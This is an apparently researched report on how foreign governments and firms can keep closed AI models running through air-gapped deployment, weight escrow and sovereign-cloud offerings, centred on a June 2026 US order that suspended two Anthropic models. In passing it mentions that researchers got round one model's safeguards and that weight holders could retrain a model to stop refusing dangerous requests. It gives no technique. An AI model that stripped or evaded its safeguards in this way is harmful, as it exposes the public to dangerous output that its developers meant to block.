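# Holding Closed AI Models Abroad: Air-Gapped Deployment and Weight Escrow

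## What a copy of the weights is, and which cutoffs it might guard against

Governments and companies in many countries rely on AI models owned and run by a handful of firms, and most of the leading firms are American. Customers use these models over the internet, and the owner or a government with legal authority over it can cut off their access. Some customers therefore want a copy on machines they physically control, so that the model keeps running if that happens. One option is an air-gapped deployment, in which the owner installs the model on machines with no outside network connection, and data and updates enter only on physical media or through a guarded transfer point. The other is weight escrow, in which a third party stores the model and gives it to the customer if agreed events occur.

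The vendor is the company that owns the model, or a cloud company that supplies it under licence. The home state is the state whose law binds the vendor, which is the United States for most of the models in question. The host state is the state where the customer's copy is located. A cutoff is any event that ends or suspends a customer's use of a model against the customer's will. Cutoffs have different causes, and a local copy helps far more with some than with others.

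### Weights, and why vendors keep them

A large language model writes text one word fragment at a time. It turns the existing text into numbers and combines them with billions or trillions of constants, called weights or parameters, to calculate a probability for every fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, to improve the model's predictions. The weights are then fixed, and the developer saves them as a set of files. Anyone with these files and the right software and machines can keep running the model for as long as the machines last, though it will fall behind newer models.

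Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and anyone may now download and run the model under Moonshot's licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells only access to the model, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with GPT.

Vendors keep the weights to themselves for commercial reasons. A customer who held the files could run the model without paying, pass it on to others, or retrain it so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. Serving everyone from shared data centres also spreads the cost of chips over many customers, and it lets the vendor watch for misuse and change the product whenever it likes. Because the customer's software sends each request to the vendor over the network, the vendor can decline to answer any of them.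 A customer who wants a local copy is trying to avoid that dependence.

### How big the file is

Vendors of closed models do not disclose how many parameters their models have, so anyone planning to store one has to estimate from open-weight models. The sum is the number of parameters times the number of bytes that each one takes up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's own description of that model, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, which is two bytes, but many then round the numbers to fewer bits to shrink the file at a small cost in precision. NVIDIA, in its notes on the model, gives the format of Kimi K3's weights as MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte:

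2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is slightly larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put it at 1.56 terabytes on the day of release. About half of the difference comes from the format, which adds one shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers. That brings storage to 4.25 bits per parameter, or 1.49 terabytes in total. The rest is presumably from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. Models often mix formats like this, so *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), a simulation study of how large models run on clusters of chips, uses published file sizes instead of a uniform figure per parameter. The four open-weight models in that study range from roughly 170 to 1,560 gigabytes.

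When a developer stores every parameter at 16 bits, multiplying the parameter count by two bytes gives nearly the exact size of the weights. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has 375 billion parameters, which comes to 750 gigabytes. The published weights take up 758 gigabytes.

A leading closed model therefore probably occupies somewhere between several hundred gigabytes and a few terabytes. This is a guess, but being wrong by a factor of two or three would make little practical difference. A file the size of Kimi K3's fits on a single desktop solid-state drive and takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit network connection. A copy small enough for a courier to carry is also small enough to steal, and much of what vendors demand in return for a copy stems from that risk.

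### What it takes to run the file

The weights alone can't answer requests. They need chips, inference software (the program that carries out the calculation), and, in most commercial products, safety filters.

The chips are the expensive part, because they must hold all of the weights in their own fast memory while the model runs. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one word fragment, according to Moonshot AI, because its design divides most of the model into 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them at a time. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, since the next fragment may use a different 16.

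The makers of vLLM, a widely used free inference program, have published a setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, and a list of chips on which they have verified the model. The guide recommends two servers for NVIDIA's H200 chip, because a standard server holds eight H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. That is about 1.13 terabytes in total, less than the 1.56 terabytes of weights. Sixteen chips are enough to load the model, with some memory left over for the text it is working on, but serving many people at once takes more. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production use and has published no minimum, according to the hosting company Northflank (2026).

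Software is a smaller expense but can be just as much of an obstacle. Kimi K3 needed a custom build of vLLM that works with only one generation of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. Open-weight developers have good reason to help outsiders write such software, but a closed vendor normally uses its own and keeps it secret. A usable copy therefore includes that software as well as the weights. A customer who received only the weights might have to spend months writing a replacement, and would need a detailed description of the model's design even to begin.

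Safety filters sit outside the weights. Anthropic's two models of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same weights. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 but without the safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A customer negotiating for "the model" therefore has to ask which of the surrounding systems come with it and who will update them.

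An air-gapped machine sends no data back to the vendor, so the vendor loses one layer of protection, the ability to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). For the most capable models, this gives a vendor a reason unrelated to piracy to refuse an air-gapped copy.

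### The shutdown of June 2026

The clearest case so far of a government cutting foreign customers off from a commercial model began on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the model went on sale. Using a big cloud company or choosing a European data centre, the protections a customer might think of first, did not help.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access for defensive security work. That Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, called officials in Washington to say that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

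How serious this was is still disputed. An administration official told Axios that no other company's models reached the level that made Mythos a national security threat. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, several older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Who was right made little difference to customers abroad, who had done nothing to cause the dispute and had no way to settle it. It was between an American company and its own government, over a weakness that a second American company had reported.

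Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and less than five after the letter. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study of the episode (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), firms and public bodies in countries allied to the United States got no notice, and their contracts gave them no claim to redress.

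Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, with financial and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the requirement's legal basis was new.

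The order was aimed at foreigners and on paper let Americans keep using the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An account typically comes with an email address, a means of payment and an internet address, none of which establishes citizenship, and a single corporate account may serve staff from twenty countries. Every mistake carried penalties, and Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone, so American companies and parts of the American government lost access too.

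#### Why another company's cloud did not help

Many customers bought Fable 5 through a cloud company and not from Anthropic directly, but they lost access too. Late on Friday AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. The full notice, which the monitoring service IsDown preserved in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), said that all other models still worked. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, also lost Fable 5.

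Before the suspension, Amazon's service for renting models, Bedrock, ran Fable 5 in northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod. Amazon's technical page for the model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, shows that a customer could confine requests to Stockholm. A European firm that had done so, perhaps to satisfy a rule about keeping data in the EU, must have lost the model along with everyone else. Choosing a region determined where the firm's data went, but the power to cut off access stayed with two American companies, one of which owned the weights and the other the machines.

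#### Whether anyone had an isolated copy

If a customer had been running Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on a disconnected machine, the shutdown would have tested whether a local copy protects against a cutoff. Nothing in the public accounts of the shutdown suggests that such a copy existed. This is weak evidence that there was none, since a government that held one might well keep it secret.

The closest available evidence comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, but it doesn't settle whether the agency had its own copy of Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost the model as well, although one source thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The NSA could have lost access because it had no copy, or because it no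 longer had permission to use one. According to an official cited in the article, the agency's security testers lost the model because their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing. Staff who lose that authority may have to stop using a model even if a working copy remains on a machine in their building.

#### The return

The US lifted the restrictions in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, exempting "certain trusted partners" named in an annex from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. All were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*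 (2026). Project Glasswing had by then grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so a power company or bank in an allied country could be doing the same defensive work in the programme as an American one and still be waiting for an exemption. The exemption covered only Mythos 5; the letter did not mention Fable 5.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide, nineteen days after it went offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short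 of its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* by the DW journalist Shakeel Sobhan (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

Nineteen days without a three-day-old model is a modest loss. Hardly anyone can have built a critical service on Fable 5 between Tuesday and Friday, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout. Installing a model at a secure site takes longer than three days, so a customer with a local copy would almost certainly have held one of those older models. The order did not apply to them, so the copy would have made no difference. The case shows that the United States will act on this scale against allies as well as rivals, at a few hours' notice, but not that it would cut off a model on which foreign hospitals or ministries had come to depend.

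A copy of the weights also cannot guard against being denied a newer model. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. Other customers kept the access they already had but did not get the new model.

### What else can cut a customer off

A government order is the most dramatic cause of a cutoff, but it may not be the most likely. Other causes differ in who acts, how much notice the customer gets, and whether the problem is with the model, the machines or the customer.

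The most common kind of cutoff is commercial. Vendors raise prices, change what a subscription includes, and retire old models in favour of new ones. Amazon's page for Fable 5 has an entry for an end-of-life date, which is still blank. Retirement usually comes with notice and a successor, and for many customers the successor is an improvement. It hurts customers who have tested and certified a system around one version, because they have to repeat the tests even if the new model is better.

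A shortage of computing capacity is less visible, because a vendor with too few chips can slow its service, ration it, or favour some customers without ending any contract. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on most plans use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and only for extra payment after that. The company did not give a reason. It may have been a pricing decision, but customers would see much the same thing in a shortage. Woodward and Rogoyski list the scarcity of AI chips and memory among the reasons to consider the supply of models unstable.

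They also write that most of the leading commercial developers have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate. An insolvent vendor might shut down its servers because it could not pay for them, or a buyer might take over the company and drop the product. In either case, a customer with a copy of the weights would still have a working model, but its right to keep using the model would then depend on insolvency law.

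A vendor may also object to how a customer uses its model. Anthropic refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk (Jeremy Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In that case the customer ended the relationship, but a vendor could easily close a smaller customer's account over a similar dispute. If the model ran on an air-gapped machine, the vendor could neither see the disputed use nor stop it remotely. A copy therefore protects the customer best against this cause of cutoff, which is also the one the vendor least wants customers protected from.

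Sanctions can target a single customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian company Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. The suspension involved ordinary office software, but a vendor could cut off access to an AI model in the same way. Neither the United States nor India had imposed the sanctions. A vendor that does business in many places may comply with the law of any of them, so a customer that considers only its own government's relations with Washington will miss part of the risk.

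A vendor can also cut off a customer by mistake. On 19 May 2026, after what it took to be suspicious activity, Google Cloud suspended without warning the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for more than three million users. Service took about eight hours to recover fully, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). The outage also reached programs that Railway was running on other companies' clouds, because they depended on something in the suspended account. Anyone commissioning a local copy should check for a similar dependency, because a model that must contact the vendor every morning to confirm its licence will fail the first time the vendor does not reply, even if it runs on the customer's own premises.

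Finally, a damaged cable, an attack or a war can break the network link. A local copy is easiest to justify in this case, because the vendor is still willing to serve the customer and no law prevents the customer from using what is on site.

### Leicht's three levels of risk

Whether a copy is worth its cost depends on which of these dangers the customer fears. Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how "middle powers" (roughly, influential countries other than the United States and China) should buy AI from abroad, distinguishes three levels of risk. Leicht argues that each calls for a different remedy, so a government that buys the wrong one either stays exposed or wastes its money.

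At the first level, the vendor gradually raises prices or drops the full-strength model from next year's contract, as any slightly predatory software company might. Leicht's remedy is competition, through contracts and software that let the importer change vendors. He thinks an expensive independent system is out of proportion to this problem, and he is surely right.

At the second level, exporters restrict supply, and Leicht compares them to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Running a model takes a continuous supply of computing power, which its owner can always use for something else, so an exporter may limit foreign customers' access to keep prices high or to free chips for its own training runs. It can also claim a shortage that no contract covers. Leicht recommends buying from providers in several countries and, at some cost, building computing capacity at home.

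The third level is a complete cutoff, like one Russia might impose on its gas exports. Leicht calls this a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He doubts that any importer can fully insure against it, since an economy built to survive a cutoff would be too inefficient in normal times. To limit the damage, he suggests that a country could run its national security applications in its own high-security data centres, under suitable contracts with developers, and could sustain a somewhat weaker developer among close allies, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

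Leicht also writes that "you can't stockpile AI capability". This is true of the service, which exists only while chips are running, but a country can store weights on a drive and own the chips to run them. It needs both to have a stockpile, and the chips must be powered, staffed and reserved for the purpose before the emergency, which is the expensive part. Weights with no cluster to load them on would be no help at the second level and little help at the third.

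The events of June 2026 belong at Leicht's third level but fit it awkwardly. At that level an exporter cuts off a country to put pressure on it, whereas the Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to two models because it was alarmed by what they could do, and then restored it. Several other causes fall outside Leicht's scheme, because insolvency, a mistaken suspension and a severed cable involve no exporter trying to gain anything. A buyer writing a contract needs the longer list of causes, because the contract has to describe each one in words that a court or an escrow agent can apply.

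The table below shows which causes of a cutoff a local copy could protect against in principle. It assumes that the customer has the weights, inference software, filters and enough chips on site, and that no step requires contact with the vendor. "Runs" means that the model keeps producing output, whether or not the customer is allowed to use it.

| Cause of the cutoff | Could a local copy cover it? | What limits the protection |
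|---|---|---|
| Price rise or withdrawal of the product | Yes, for the version already installed | The licence may expire, and changing vendors is usually cheaper |
| Shortage of computing capacity at the vendor | Yes | Only as far as the customer's own chips go |
| Insolvency of the vendor | Yes, the copy runs | Fixes stop, and the right to use the copy may be in doubt |
| Vendor's objection to a use | The copy runs | Continued use may breach the contract, and the vendor can withhold updates |
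| Order by the home state | The copy runs if it arrived before the order | The order may forbid use, updates or repairs, and a model not yet delivered stays out of reach |
| Sanctions on one customer | The copy runs | Suppliers of parts, software and technicians may all withdraw |
| Account suspended by mistake | Yes | None, provided that nothing on site depends on the account |
| Broken network link | Yes | Users must be able to reach the site by a local network |

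## Choosing where the model runs and who holds what

The protections in the table above depend on the customer having everything on site and never needing to contact the vendor. Much of what vendors sell as "sovereign" AI does not meet that condition. A foreign customer can choose a vendor-run data centre in its own country, a cloud that a national partner runs on the vendor's software, an on-site machine that stays connected to the vendor, or an air-gapped machine. The customer's physical control increases in that order, but its protection against a cutoff increases less steadily, because an on-site machine can still depend on contact with the vendor every half-hour.

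### The Stanford survey

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), is the broadest account of this market. It reviews public information about the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's AWS and OpenAI, and looks more loosely at smaller companies around the world. Most of its evidence comes from the companies' own press releases, technical blogs and partner announcements. The survey counts only projects that their sellers present in terms of sovereignty, so it includes Google's and Microsoft's promises of local processing but excludes AWS's ordinary regional data centres. It records what companies offer and did not test whether any of these systems would keep running if the vendor withdrew.

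The brief sorts cloud products into three tiers. In tier 1, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds software controls over where data goes. In tier 2, a local organisation operates the cloud and decides which administrators get access. Tier 3 covers disconnected and air-gapped systems managed by cleared local staff. Meinhardt and colleagues mapped the first two tiers by country. They did not map the third, which matters most to anyone worried about a cutoff, because companies disclose too little about it. They also put all of Google Distributed Cloud in tier 3, although one of its two versions stops working when it loses contact with Google.

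They conclude that the big American offerings "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". Customers gain control over where their data is stored and sometimes over who operates the machines, but the chips, cloud software and models still come from American companies, whose most viable rivals are also American. The smaller "sovereign" firms abroad mostly build on Nvidia's chips or on models from foreign developers.

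Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and James Landay, one of the brief's four authors, consults for Google. The funding is little reason to doubt the finding of continued dependence, which hardly flatters those companies. The brief also advises governments to accept some dependence on American suppliers. That advice favors the funders more, so readers may want to judge it separately.

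### A region run by the vendor

In September 2025, Google Cloud told Brazilian customers that from November they could store their data in Brazil and process it there with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2025). It also offered them Gemini on an air-gapped system. Google presented both as ways to use new models on data that has to stay where it is. It made a similar pair of offers in Singapore, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific.

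The two products offer similar control over where data is located, but nearly opposite protection against a cutoff. Google runs the local region, so it can end the service in Brazil as easily as in Virginia. Buyers of sovereign AI often mistake local data storage for control of the model. The European firms that had confined Fable 5 to Stockholm had local processing, but that didn't give them control of the model.

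Encryption keys can cause the same confusion. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how a customer of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep the keys to its data outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time, after which Microsoft can't read the data. Microsoft can still cut off the customer's access to the model, because the keys only protect the customer's data. Stanciuc reported in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (2026) that in October 2026 Microsoft added a scheme in which partners in the EU oversee its engineers' access. Those partners still can't run the model without the engineers.

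The vendor also decides how long each version lasts. *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* (2026), by the IT firm KBY Technologies, counts 29 models on Microsoft's schedule that were due to stop working within eight weeks, 20 of them with no replacement listed. Google Cloud set 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, less than a year after Brazilian customers were due to get it.

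In return, the customer gets new models early. Microsoft's public cloud had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, according to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026). A vendor-run region is probably the right purchase for a customer who worries mainly about price, since the customer doesn't have to commit to any hardware and can leave more easily than with the other three options.

### A cloud run by a national partner

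France has two clouds of this kind. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence and technology group Thales, runs on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's. Their main purpose is to put data out of reach of the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets the authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. The protection is meant to come from having a French operator under French law. Both companies designed their services around SecNumCloud, France's highest standard for cloud security.

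Amazon's AWS European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from the rest of Amazon's network, and only staff who live in the EU operate it, but AWS owns all of it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives narrower legal protection than ownership by a partner does.

According to *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, Microsoft's new AI products for the customer's own premises help with operational resilience but leave the customer exposed to American law, so Bleu, a partner's cloud, remains the only sovereign option. That is a reasonable answer if the danger is a foreign court order for data. If the danger is a cutoff, a buyer who knows that a French company employs the administrators still needs to know whether the partner has the weights of any closed model on its own machines, and how long its cloud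 would run without new software from Google or Microsoft.

### Gemini on site, with a line to Google

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) is Google's cloud software packaged to run outside Google's data centres. In April 2025, Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* announced that Gemini would run on it. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first top-tier closed model offered this way, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises deployment of their latest models.

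A customer of the connected version buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, built exactly to the specification in Google Cloud's documentation. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The whole model has to fit in the server's 1.13 terabytes of chip memory. The customer maintains the machine and Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs under confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt data and code in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read them. The customer therefore has the weights in its building but cannot copy or inspect them.

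To show that nobody has tampered with it, the machine must also keep sending Google attestations, which are statements signed by the chip about the hardware and software it is running. If contact with Google fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the model shuts down until contact resumes.

That rule defeats most of the reasons for wanting a local copy. A severed cable is the danger an on-site model should survive most easily, but it would stop connected Gemini after half an hour. Under an order like the one of June 2026, Google would not need to send a shutdown command, because the model would stop on its own after Google stopped answering.

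The system is tied to Google in other ways. It needs a Google Cloud billing account and, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, an internet connection of at least one gigabit per second. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) state that in the first preview, the credentials for reaching the model expire after 14 days. A customer whose model fails to deploy has to call a Google representative.

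Customers who buy GDC for other reasons may not mind any of this. Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT company, as saying that it uses Gemini on GDC to analyse readings from factory equipment and predict faults, without the delay of sending them to a distant cloud and without giving up control of its intellectual property. Sambi does not say whether Samsung's system is connected or air-gapped.

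### Without a connection

Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). This version runs on Google-supplied hardware and works without any connection to Google.

The early customers named in Google's announcement are three Singaporean agencies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the cloud company Liquid C2. The agencies are the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which does technical work for national security; GovTech, which builds the government's digital services; and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other home affairs departments. Google cited these customers for their encouraging early feedback, and DataCenterNews Asia Pacific wrote that the Singaporean agencies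 "will be" among the first to get access. Neither account shows that any of the customers now relies on Gemini in daily work, or what right they would have to keep using it if Google withdrew.

Meinhardt and colleagues also cite air-gapped systems that the company DNeX operates in Malaysia and a cloud that AWS provides for British intelligence agencies. Amazon also has isolated regions for American top-secret work, which are discussed later with other classified networks. The brief does not name the models that run in any of these places. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated such systems really are, and suggest that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because they depend so heavily on American cloud companies.

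Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, offers the product that goes furthest in putting Gemini on other people's property. Announced on 22 April 2026, it is a single Dell server with eight Nvidia chips that runs Gemini fully disconnected, in either Cirrascale's data centres or the customer's. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the server. "Google doesn't own this hardware," Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Driggers suggested it for smaller countries that require data to stay within their borders and have no Google data centre. The minimum order is one server, and customers can pay by user, by the amount of text processed or at a flat rate.

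Owning the server gives the customer only limited control over the model. According to Driggers, the model exists only in volatile memory and is lost when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the server shuts down, marks itself as violated and must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer either connects the server to Google over a private line or has it swapped for another. After a cutoff, a foreign customer might be unable to return the server, connect it to Google or have it swapped.

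Driggers was selling the appliance, and VentureBeat's article does not explain how the model restarts after an ordinary power failure. The server could reload it from an encrypted copy on its own drives if the key were also on site. If the server has to fetch the weights or the key from Google, the first long power failure after a cutoff would end the service.

### What Microsoft, OpenAI and the smaller vendors install

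Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud runs on Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own machines. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft made Foundry Local, the part that runs AI models, generally available on Azure Local for both connected and disconnected use (Microsoft, 2026). When the system is disconnected, on-site management software controls it, according to Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026). Customers pick models from a catalogue or bring their own.

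Microsoft's descriptions of the catalogue name none of OpenAI's closed models, despite the two companies' long partnership. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* (2026) advertises an "OpenAI-compatible" interface, which means only that a program written for OpenAI's service can send requests in the same format to another model. A customer could run open-weight models on the system, including the few that OpenAI has published. Anyone who wants a closed GPT model on a disconnected Microsoft system should ask for it by version number and assume it is unavailable until Microsoft confirms otherwise in writing.

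Two of the November announcements would help in a cutoff if they work as described. Microsoft is previewing a way to disconnect a connected installation without interrupting what is running, so a customer could have the convenience of a connection in normal times and disconnect if relations worsen. The buyer should find out whether the switch needs anything from Microsoft, because the customer may have to disconnect when Microsoft is not allowed to help. Microsoft also promised support for servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which would suit larger models, though InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave no date.

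OpenAI's own programme, OpenAI for Countries, offers a different arrangement. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 of its projects under way in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's scheme for building data centres, and six dealt only with education. In the data-centre projects, governments and local companies help pay for computing capacity that can run OpenAI's models on national territory, and OpenAI adapts the models to local languages and needs. The partners cannot inspect or alter the models. A country could pay for the building and even the chips and still suddenly lose access to the model. If it owned the chips outright, it could load an open-weight model instead, and that option would be worth securing in the contract. The projects also may not go ahead. OpenAI had shelved its British one by the time the brief appeared.

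Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, install closed models on customers' own machines. Both are trying to expand that market. Dell expanded a partnership with Cohere for on-premises AI in 2025, CIO Dive reported, and Cohere has since agreed to take over the German developer Aleph Alpha. An American order to American developers would not bind Mistral and Cohere in the same way, though it could still cover the Nvidia chips their models run on. The drawback is that their models are less capable. Leicht's suggestion that allies support Mistral as a fallback already assumed a somewhat weaker developer. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so a customer should check whether an open one would be enough before negotiating for a closed one.

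### How old the on-site model is

An on-site model usually trails the vendor's newest, and vendors rarely make clear by how much. At first the gap looked small. Google planned to bring Gemini 2.5 Pro, part of its newest generation at the time, to customers' premises in 2025, including air-gapped sites, according to TechTarget. Google then released Gemini 3 in November 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025) and 3 Flash in December (Google, 2025). Google Cloud's undated documentation for connected Gemini lists only 2.5 Flash, and the product's release notes include only the preview of 3 September 2025. Google has since released more Flash models, including 3.5 Flash, according to The Decoder.

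The on-site version can be older and also take in less text at once. The documentation lists the model as "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k", presumably because it can take in about 128,000 word fragments at a time. Shirodkar's announcement had advertised a million.

Sambi wrote in April 2026 that connected customers could try "the latest Gemini Flash models" on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but did not give a version. The server in the documentation has the older H200 chips, so a customer that bought this certified machine a few months earlier may need a new one to run the new model. For the air-gapped system, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* names only two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, and no version of Gemini. Driggers promised VentureBeat "full blown Gemini", also without specifying a version.

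Customers that update on physical media add a further delay. If a new model reaches the on-site product six months after its release and the customer installs updates once a year, the customer's model would be between six and eighteen months behind on the day of a cutoff, and would fall further behind after that. For some customers the slower pace is an advantage. A ministry that has spent a year certifying a system around Gemini 2.5 could keep running an air-gapped copy after Google retires the model from its public cloud, if its licence allows.

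### Who holds what

The table shows who holds each part of these arrangements. The decryption keys unlock the model's weights, not the customer's data. "Not public" means the companies' published descriptions do not make this clear.

| Product | Building | Hardware | Weights file | Decryption keys | Administrator access | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in a Google region (Brazil, Singapore) | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google |
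| S3NS and Bleu | Partner | Partner | Not public | Not public | Partner | Google or Microsoft supplies the cloud software |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon | On Amazon's machines | Not public | Amazon's staff in the EU | Amazon |
| OpenAI for Countries data centres | Varies by project | Varies by project | OpenAI | Not public | Not public | OpenAI |
| Gemini on GDC, connected | Customer | Customer | Sealed on the customer's machine | Google, in effect, through the 30-minute check | Google for the software, customer for the machine | Google |
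| Gemini on GDC, air-gapped | Customer | Supplied by Google | On site | Not public | Cleared local staff | Google |
| Cirrascale appliance | Customer or Cirrascale | Customer or Cirrascale | Sealed in the appliance | Not public | Cirrascale, with usage settings for the customer | Google, by private line or server swap |
| Microsoft Foundry Local, disconnected | Customer | Customer | Customer, for models it brings | Customer, for models it brings | Customer | Microsoft for the software, customer for its own models |
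| Mistral or Cohere on site | Customer | Customer | On the customer's machines | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Mistral or Cohere |

In each row, whatever neither the customer nor a domestic partner holds is left with the vendor, and this determines what happens to the model after a cutoff. If the vendor holds only the updates, the model keeps running but receives no new versions or fixes. If the vendor's staff are also the only administrators, the model runs until something breaks that only they can repair. If the vendor controls the keys, the model runs until the machine next needs one, which could be at the next restart. If the vendor owns the machines, it can turn them off.

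The number of cells in the customer's name is therefore a poor guide to how long a deployment would last. Connected Gemini puts the building, the hardware and the weights on the customer's side, yet it would run only half an hour longer than a model in a Google region. The two air-gapped Gemini products might run for years or fail at the first restart, depending on information in one column that their sellers have not published. A buyer can settle much of this before paying by disconnecting the machine, switching it off for a day and checking whether the model restarts without outside help.

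## Getting permission to send the weights abroad

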